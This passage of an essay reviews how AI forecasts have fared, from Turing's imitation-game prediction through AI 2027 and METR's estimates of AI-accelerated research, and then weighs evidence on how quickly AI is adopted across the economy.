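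Alan Turing was more cautious. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. GPT-4 met that standard in an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, in 2024, 74 years after his forecast, which is an overrun of about 50%. Simon's boldest forecast, made in 1965, was that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They still can't, so the overrun has passed 200%.

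The chess forecasts kept slipping, which prompted Hofstadter's law. In 1968 the chess player David Levy bet John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, that no program would beat him within a decade, and Levy won. Simon and Newell had hoped that programs could use rules of thumb, as human players do, and search few moves. Deep Blue instead examined about 200 million positions a second, far more than any computer of the 1950s could. Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would also have general intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

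Some early forecasts were too pessimistic. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that computers might need a hundred years to beat people at the board game Go. It took 19. In a 2016 survey, which is a better test than famous predictions, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events and judged them "just right". An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in a tournament with cash prizes on the site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) but overestimated growth in computing power.

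### Forecasts overtaken within months

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed how AI forecasts had fared over the previous 18 months. He reports that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. Anyone who assumed that what these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

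By the usual measure, that is an overrun of up to 200%, which would be poor for a software project. Todd can call it slight because the error is at most a year, but an error of that size means most of the leaders' predictions would fail a strict test of their dates. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that tracks the boldest public predictions, counted only one success among the five it had settled by September. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Altman's prediction depended on employers as well as on what AI could do.

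Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. He forecast that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but the best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks. The outcomes of his other three formal forecasts were within the ranges he gave or on course to be.

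The panel's later forecasts became outdated even faster. In April and May 2026, it forecast AI's time horizon at the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

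Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had a similar experience with the horizon at 50% success, which is longer because the standard is lower. In mid-January 2026 the best model could manage tasks of about five hours, and she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after the previous leader. One more doubling would reach her forecast, and ten months of the year remained. In March, Cotra (2026) raised her forecast to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she also had evidence from the 19 tasks in the test that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

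One group of 421 people did much better in a survey that asked them to forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
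| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. These forecasters were unusual, since half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They were also looking only about a year ahead, and many could take account of o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the median FrontierMath forecast made before that announcement was below 24%, which o3 scored within weeks, in December 2024.

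### The theorem expected in 2054

The largest error was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of these seven problems in 2000.

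One of the seven problems is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. A computer can check every step, and the community that maintains the checking software certified the proof the next day. The researchers had expected a solution to take about 30 years. It took less than two, about 93% less time than they expected. OpenAI had published a solution to another of the seven in September 2026.

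The expert panel came closer, partly because its question also counted AI that "substantially" assisted a human mathematician. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance of this by 2040. The median for 2027 was only 10%, but a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so a single surprise doesn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated. The surprises in mathematics, programming and time horizons were nearly all in the same direction, which is stronger evidence of poor calibration.

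Todd had put the chance of the breakthrough happening by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and finding something new. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Grading *AI 2027*

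Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. It includes many figures for the months before that, so people can check whether AI progress is on schedule.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. Overall, they found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, which they revised to about 75% in July 2026 after more data came in. If progress continues at a pace p, everything takes 1/p times as long as predicted, so a pace of 65% means an overrun of 54%, and a pace of 75% means an overrun of 33%.

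The results varied by subject. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Company revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, while AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the scenario's model, but only 66% of the pace on a published graph that contained an error. Averaging the results by category gave an overall figure of 65%, and giving every prediction equal weight would have raised it to 75%.

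A scenario can overestimate the pace of AI progress and still be more accurate than nearly every other forecast. If AI advanced at 75% of the scenario's pace, it would make 15 months' worth of the predicted progress in 20 months, so the scenario would be five months ahead of events. A forecast of half the scenario's pace would predict ten months' worth and be five months behind, and any slower forecast would be further off. Todd, whose own expectations were too cautious, considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

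Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their dates later and then earlier. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year, but his median was already 2028. By January 2026 they expected important milestones later still, and newspapers reported that they had postponed their predictions. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the reports exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with new medians. Then the medians began to move earlier. The table shows their dates for an automated coder, meaning AI that writes software well enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

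| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace of events at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. Over seven months, Kokotajlo's expected date moved about two years closer, the opposite of what happened with the chess champion.

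A much larger revision followed in November, after METR investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the investigators spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions.

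In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's help alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This part of the scenario had been behind schedule in February and was now five months ahead. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

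They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration, gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate. That outcome was very unlikely under the model, so these runs are among its least typical, and the group has no firm explanation of why the model was wrong. The simpler methods are more convincing, but they all depend on the same short period of rapid progress. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that dates should move earlier, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

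### Why forecasters expected slower progress

AI capabilities began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and a return to the older one. Similarly, Cotra started from the older trend, which implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised her forecast only to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster.

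Small differences in growth rate compound quickly. In April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four. Over two years, the earlier estimate implies about 21-fold growth and the later one 64-fold. Expecting growth to return to its long-run average is usually sensible, because most unusually fast periods end. Taking the outside view naturally leads to this expectation, which may help explain why superforecasters did so badly.

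Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. In one simple version, the odds of solving a problem (successes divided by failures) grow by the same factor in each period. The table compares this curve with a straight line through its first two scores.

| Months | Score if the odds quadruple every six months | Straight line |
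|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 8% | 8% |
| 12 | 25% | 14% |
| 18 | 57% | 20% |
| 24 | 84% | 26% |
| 30 | 95% | 32% |

After two years the straight line is 58 points too low, although the system has improved at a steady rate. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

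Knowing about the curve doesn't guarantee a good forecast, because nobody knows in advance where it will flatten. Some of the survey's forecasters expected SWE-bench scores to keep climbing steeply from 72%. The median forecast was 88%, but the best score was about 81%.

Forecasters also gave too little weight to AI's help in improving AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how large that help must be. Capabilities depend on better algorithms as well as on computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

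speed of algorithmic progress = √(research work × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, doubling the speed therefore requires four times as much research work, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. In informal polls, the staff reported about twelve times.

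Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds this implausible. He calculates that if AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of them than give up its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest models, which he calculates implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That figure understates the effect of AI, because the alternative was an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than no AI at all. His stronger objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training but not for experiments, and a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. Doubling the computing power for experiments relative to the trend would by itself make progress about 1.24 times as fast.

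Even if Cotra is right, AI's help explains only some of the errors. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. By then, AI had already passed Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026. Forecasters in early 2025 could also reasonably expect little help from AI, since METR's trial that spring found that AI tools made experienced developers slower. *AI 2027* included AI's help in its forecasts but still underestimated how large that help would be by November 2026.

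### Objections to the scoring

Most forecasts that people can score concern benchmarks, which researchers design around tasks that are easy to mark. Companies can train their systems on similar tasks. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench's problems give quick, clear feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A high score on RE-Bench therefore doesn't show that AI can do real AI research. METR's evidence from Anthropic has the same limitation, since much of it concerns tasks with clear answers.

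The Riemann hypothesis is a partial answer to this objection. Nobody chose it to suit AI, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 160 years. But a computer can check a proof, unlike a business plan or a medical diagnosis, so AI could be far ahead of forecasts in mathematics and programming but closer to them elsewhere.

Time horizons are also getting harder to interpret. METR's tests contain few very long tasks, and Cotra doubts that its staff can create enough new ones to keep up. She also questions what a very long horizon would mean. People can usually divide a month-long software project into smaller pieces, so a system that reliably completes two-week tasks might manage much larger projects. But it might also fail because no human or AI understands how the pieces fit together.

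Eighteen months is a short period to judge from, and the forecasts are not independent. A single acceleration made nearly all of them look too cautious, and a slowdown would have made many look too optimistic. In February 2026 progress appeared to be about a third slower than *AI 2027* had predicted, but by November its authors thought an important part of the forecast was ahead of schedule.

A short period also distorts the record of long-range forecasts. The researchers who expected a famous theorem in 2054 could be proved too pessimistic in 2026, but they could not be proved too optimistic before 2054. The long-range forecasts that have already failed are therefore mostly too pessimistic. Old collections have the reverse problem, because they are missing the latest arrivals. Forecasts of a score on a fixed date, such as Todd's 32%, avoid the problem because they can turn out too high or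 too low.

The most dramatic forecasts are for dates that have not yet arrived. *AI 2027* forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but the median expert on the panel does not expect artificial general intelligence until 2050, and the median superforecaster until 2047. The panel's definition requires a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every job that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost. Tadepalli notes that even if AI automates AI research, it may still need data from other fields that takes time to collect. METR's findings can't resolve this because they cover only AI research.

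The accuracy of benchmark forecasts hasn't shown whether shorter or longer AI timelines are right. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

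## How fast AI is being put to use

By October 2026 AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, but only 24.6% of American firms had used it in the previous two weeks, according to Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in April 2025 that large economic effects would take decades even if capabilities improved quickly. Their critics think AI can avoid much of what slowed earlier technologies.

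### The normal-technology argument

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it will change the economy in the usual way, through invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. They argue that something limits the speed of each stage. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also call electricity a normal technology.

Invention slows when researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others, as they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. Innovation is also slow where mistakes can do harm. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a game harms nobody. Self-driving cars also improved with practice, but their developers had to expand that practice gradually for safety. Even where mistakes are harmless, much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to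 learn it separately in each industry or firm.

Adoption and diffusion depend on how quickly people, firms and legislators adapt, as the spread of electric factories did. Having few users also slows a product's improvement, because developers learn about its faults from the people who use it. Slow improvement then gives other people less reason to start using it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but lawyers spend much of their time on work with no single correct answer. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, explains that if they are right, people overestimate both what AI can do today and how fast it has been improving.

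The argument is hard to test. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call its core a very weak claim, almost a tautology to anyone who shares their view. They say that a breakthrough shouldn't make people doubt it and a disappointing model shouldn't make people believe it. If so, the surprises in mathematics and programming don't count against the argument, and only data on AI's use and its effects can. Narayanan and Kapoor did make one short-term forecast. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked them about the world in 2027, they said it would look much as it did in 2025.

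### Prediction tools in hospitals

One example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American medical-records software company, offered it to hospitals as an early warning system. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports that 170 hospitals and other providers had introduced it since 2017, but that a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found it performed poorly.

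The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that suggests a reason. When the researchers gave the tool only data from before a patient's tests or treatment, it was no more accurate than a coin toss. Later records reflect what doctors already think. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood test, the software can treat the order as a sign of sepsis. It will then look accurate on old records but give the doctor almost no new information.

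This is good evidence that a tool can do well in development and be of little use on a ward, but poor evidence that hospitals adopt AI slowly, because many installed the tool before independent researchers had shown that it worked. Regulation didn't stop them, since the tool did not need a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Stanford Medicine (2025) notes that administrative software and many systems that help doctors make decisions are outside the agency's authority.

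Health care is slightly above average in the Census data, with 27.6% of businesses using AI in early October 2026. But that figure would include a clinic that uses AI only to type up dictated notes. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites American Medical Association surveys in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

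### An exception for AI that improves itself

Narayanan (2026) restated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in July. He said it holds "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The 2025 guide had already acknowledged that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if that happened.

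Narayanan doesn't expect self-improvement to transform the economy by itself. A system might design its own successor and still lack human-like abilities, and a human-like system might still be unable to do most paid work reliably. New medical treatments often need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, which computation alone can't shorten. He thinks today's models could transform the economy once firms solve the problems of reliability, integration, unwritten knowledge and regulation, which he expects to take a couple of decades.

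Narayanan said in the talk that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity, but four months later Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The talk's economic forecast doesn't depend on that judgment, but his doubts about self-improvement partly do.

### Counting users

The Census Bureau began asking firms about AI in September 2023. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms at that time had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and that the share had risen to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau started asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%.

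The share using AI rose about 2.7-fold under the old question and 1.4-fold under the new one, or a little under fourfold in total. Joining the two series would make the growth look almost sevenfold in three years, from 3.7% to 24.6%, because it would include the jump caused by the change of wording.

The count gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts figures showing that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October 2026. Adoption looks broadly similar in Europe, where Eurostat's survey for 2025 found that 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier.

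Surveys of people give higher figures than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some probably did so without their employers' knowledge. The highest figures come from executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms used AI.

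| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Has the firm used AI in the past two weeks? | 24.6% of US firms, autumn 2026 | Kent Applied |
| How many people work at such firms? | 32% of US workers, winter 2025–26 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Do you use generative AI for work? | 41% of US respondents, November 2025 | Allen |
| How long do executives use AI? | 1.5 hours a week on average | Yotzov and colleagues |
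| Has AI affected jobs or productivity at your firm in the past three years? | No, according to nine in ten executives | Yotzov and colleagues |

Firms have forecast their own AI use fairly well, at least over six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms expected at the beginning of 2025 to be using AI within six months, which turned out to be about right. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, when asked between December 2025 and May 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months. The actual share that October was slightly higher. These forecasts don't cover how much the firms would use AI or what they would gain from it.

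### How one office can give four answers

Suppose an office has 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week. Seventy have tried AI, and forty use it every week on tasks that take them three hours with it instead of four. Nobody has changed how the office divides up its work.

A survey of the office would put AI adoption at 70% if it counted everyone who has tried AI, 40% if it counted weekly users, and zero if it counted reorganised work. AI helps with 160 of the office's 4,000 hours of work (4%) and saves 40 hours (1%). If the employees spend those 40 hours on longer reports that nobody reads, measured output won't rise. All these figures are correct, and someone could use them to argue that AI is everywhere or that it has changed nothing.

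Narayanan's slides contain a similar calculation for the United States. About 40% of adults were using generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If it saves a quarter of those hours, labour productivity rises by 0.125% to 0.875%. The executives' 1.5 hours would be just under 4% of a 40-hour week, slightly above the 3.5% upper figure for assisted work hours.

Hours of use are becoming a worse measure of AI adoption as AI systems work for longer without help. If someone spends ten minutes giving an AI agent a task that would have taken them a week, a survey of hours would show only ten minutes of use, even though the AI did most of their work for that week.

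Reorganised work is the hardest of the four to measure, and the best available figure is little more than an impression. It comes from Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, in an interview reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026) for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Furman says that most firms hardly use AI. Some have become less productive because their staff are still working out how to use it, as the J-curve predicts, and perhaps 10% have worked it out and gained a lot.

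Large gains in a few firms would barely show in national figures. If 10% of firms became 10% more productive, 20% became 3% less productive and the rest didn't change, average productivity would rise by only 0.4%, assuming the firms were the same size.

### Revenue, GDP and productivity

AI companies' sales have grown much faster than anything their customers report. Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. In 2025 these companies' revenue slightly exceeded even the forecast in *AI 2027*.

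Revenue is better evidence than survey answers because it shows that customers are willing to pay, but it doesn't show that they produce more. If a law firm spends $1 million on AI and sells the same services as before, GDP doesn't change, because the law firm's higher costs offset the value the AI company adds. GDP also leaves out most of what people gain from free chatbots, as RAND points out.

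So far AI has raised GDP mainly by increasing demand, through spending on data centres and a boom in share prices. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, put the data-centre boom into the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumes that three-quarters of this went on imports, which don't add to GDP, leaving about 0.3%. Rising share prices also make people feel richer and spend more, which brings the total to about 0.6%. These figures cover the effects of data-centre spending and investors' hopes, but exclude any productivity gains from using AI. Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large".

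Feng reports Furman's estimate that American labour productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and that AI may have contributed about half a percentage point over the whole period. That would be roughly 1/28 of a total rise of about 14%. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* questions whether technology explains the improvement, because the gain disappears after correcting for the business cycle. In a boom, firms work their staff and machines harder, so output per hour can rise without new technology.

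Total employment shows little sign of an effect either. Tabarrok reports that in the Census survey for the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their number of employees over the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier. Carollo and colleagues do find evidence of some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations.

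Expectations are higher, but not dramatic. The executives in the four-country survey expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years, a little under half a percentage point a year. Furman expects national productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%, compared with the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Over ten years, output per hour would rise by 16% at 1.5% annual growth, 28% at 2.5%, and 159% at 10%.

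### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

A factory owner in 1900 who wanted the full benefit of electricity had to buy motors and often a new building. Office workers today already have computers and internet connections, so a new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people the day it is released. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this comparison because computers were expensive and their buyers may have used them for many more hours than people spend using generative AI.

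One striking piece of evidence for slow adoption is that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically when to think. This supports critics of the slow-adoption view, because a product change removed the need for millions of people to change their habits, which they had not done in a year.

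AI may also be able to help install itself, whereas electric motors couldn't help redesign the factories that used them. Connecting AI to a company's old software is largely a programming job, and programming is one of the things AI does best. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the possibility that future systems will adapt to each organisation and learn on the job, as new employees do. Installation still takes people, and OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor manufacturer John Deere.

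If AI could do everything a remote employee does, a firm might not need to redesign anything. The AI would take instructions by email, use the same programs as human staff and produce the same reports. Suppose a fifth of a company's remote staff leave each year, and the company gives their work to AI instead of hiring replacements. After five years it would have replaced 67% of them without dismissing anyone or reorganising a department. The history of factories would then be a poor guide to adoption, and firms' experience of hiring or outsourcing might be a better one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also rejects the view of AI as merely a new tool and disputes the essay's reference class.

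Narayanan's best answer to this is that AI is unreliable. Suppose an AI agent succeeds at 70 out of 100 tasks. If it always succeeds at the same 70, a firm can give it those and keep people on the other 30. If it fails unpredictably, somebody has to check all 100. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This finding would explain why firms use AI to help employees much more than to replace them, but it covers only past models, and a large improvement in reliability would remove much of the obstacle to replacing employees.

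Better data could help decide between the two views.

| What to measure | Slow diffusion | Fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI does | Rises slowly even after large improvements in AI | Jumps soon after a better model appears |
| Firms with the largest gains | Those that spent years reorganising | Those that started recently and changed little |
| Work needed to install AI | Stays about the same for each new customer | Falls with each generation of models |
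| Hiring for remote jobs | Holds up | Falls while output keeps growing |

The employment figures so far favour Narayanan and Kapoor, but official surveys provide much less information about how far firms have installed AI and reorganised work around it. The data also arrive late, so executives who were looking back in early 2026 over the previous three years were mostly describing models far weaker than those now on sale. The case for fast diffusion depends on systems that can work alone for days, and few firms had used one by early 2026. Narayanan has said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

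### What software development shows

Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone else, so both sides of the debate cite them as evidence. Narayanan divides a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can vouch for and maintain. He estimates that writing and debugging were only about a third of the work, and that AI has not shortened the rest.

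If AI makes a share p of a job s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s).

If coding takes up one third of engineering time and AI makes it ten times as fast, engineers can produce software 1.43 times as fast overall. Even if AI wrote code instantly, they would be only 1.5 times as fast. With the tenfold speedup in coding, employers would need 30% fewer engineering hours to produce the same software. If lower costs led customers to order 43% more software, employers would need as many engineers as before.

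Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025, which is hard to reconcile with this account. If the extra code is as valuable as the old, each piece now takes an eighth (12.5%) of the time it used to. Deciding and delivering used to take about 67% of that time, so they must now take less than a fifth as long as they did. Otherwise, much of the extra code must be worth less than the old code, which is quite possible, since writing code has become so much easier. We can't tell which from lines of code, but we might from sales or the number of working features per engineer.

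Narayanan also argues that AI has not caused the layoffs at technology companies. In every case he and Kapoor examined, the company was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI. He adds that software employment grew enormously as earlier programming tools improved. His example of translators is less secure. In July 2026 he said their employment had stayed more or less stable even though AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade earlier, but his essay with Kapoor had listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses.

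Software is also an unusually easy field for AI. The work is already on a computer, programmers can test much of it automatically, and they can usually undo a mistake. A hospital or a building firm lacks most of these advantages, so its staff will probably take longer to change how they work. Still, within a few years, many programmers have gone from trying AI to handing it whole tasks. That is evidence against a rule that people always need decades to reorganise their work, but it is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that industries will move at very different speeds.

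### AI research inside the laboratories

An AI company can give a new model to its own researchers before selling it, without having to persuade customers, wait for regulators or teach outsiders how it works. The people who find a fault can often fix it themselves, and a failed experiment mostly wastes computing time. Most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are therefore short or absent, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms is no reason to expect AI companies to be slow to use their own models.

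The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that the leading laboratories would automate large parts of their research during the year. It also predicted that AI systems would expand the laboratories' effective workforces from thousands to hundreds of thousands. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace, which supports the direction of the prediction. But copies of a model share a limited supply of computing power for experiments, so the estimate doesn't justify counting every running copy as another researcher.

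Some obstacles remain even when AI developers use their own systems. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction inside the laboratories will keep AI from speeding up its own development as much as people expect. Narayanan accepts that AI could greatly improve the speed and efficiency of new models, which automatic tests can measure, but doubts that it can soon replace the creativity of the worldwide research community.

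Slow adoption in the wider economy can still hold the laboratories back by limiting their funding. Spending on American data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, according to Furman, and investors are paying for much of it because they expect future customers. If those customers take decades to reorganise their work, investors may not wait that long. The laboratories would then have to buy fewer chips for research, even if AI had become very useful to their own staff.

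## How to correct an AI forecast for past delays

When a company says that an AI system will be ready in six months, its customers, investors and regulators have to decide how much time, if any, to add to that estimate. Planners of roads and railways face the same problem, and Britain and Denmark require them to use reference class forecasting, which bases estimates on how similar past projects turned out. For AI, the hard part is deciding which past cases are similar enough to use.

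### How the method works

A forecaster first chooses past cases that resemble the new one. Flyvbjerg advises choosing a class large enough for statistics but narrow enough that the cases are comparable. The forecaster then works out how far each case overran its estimate and decides where the new case belongs in the distribution of overruns.

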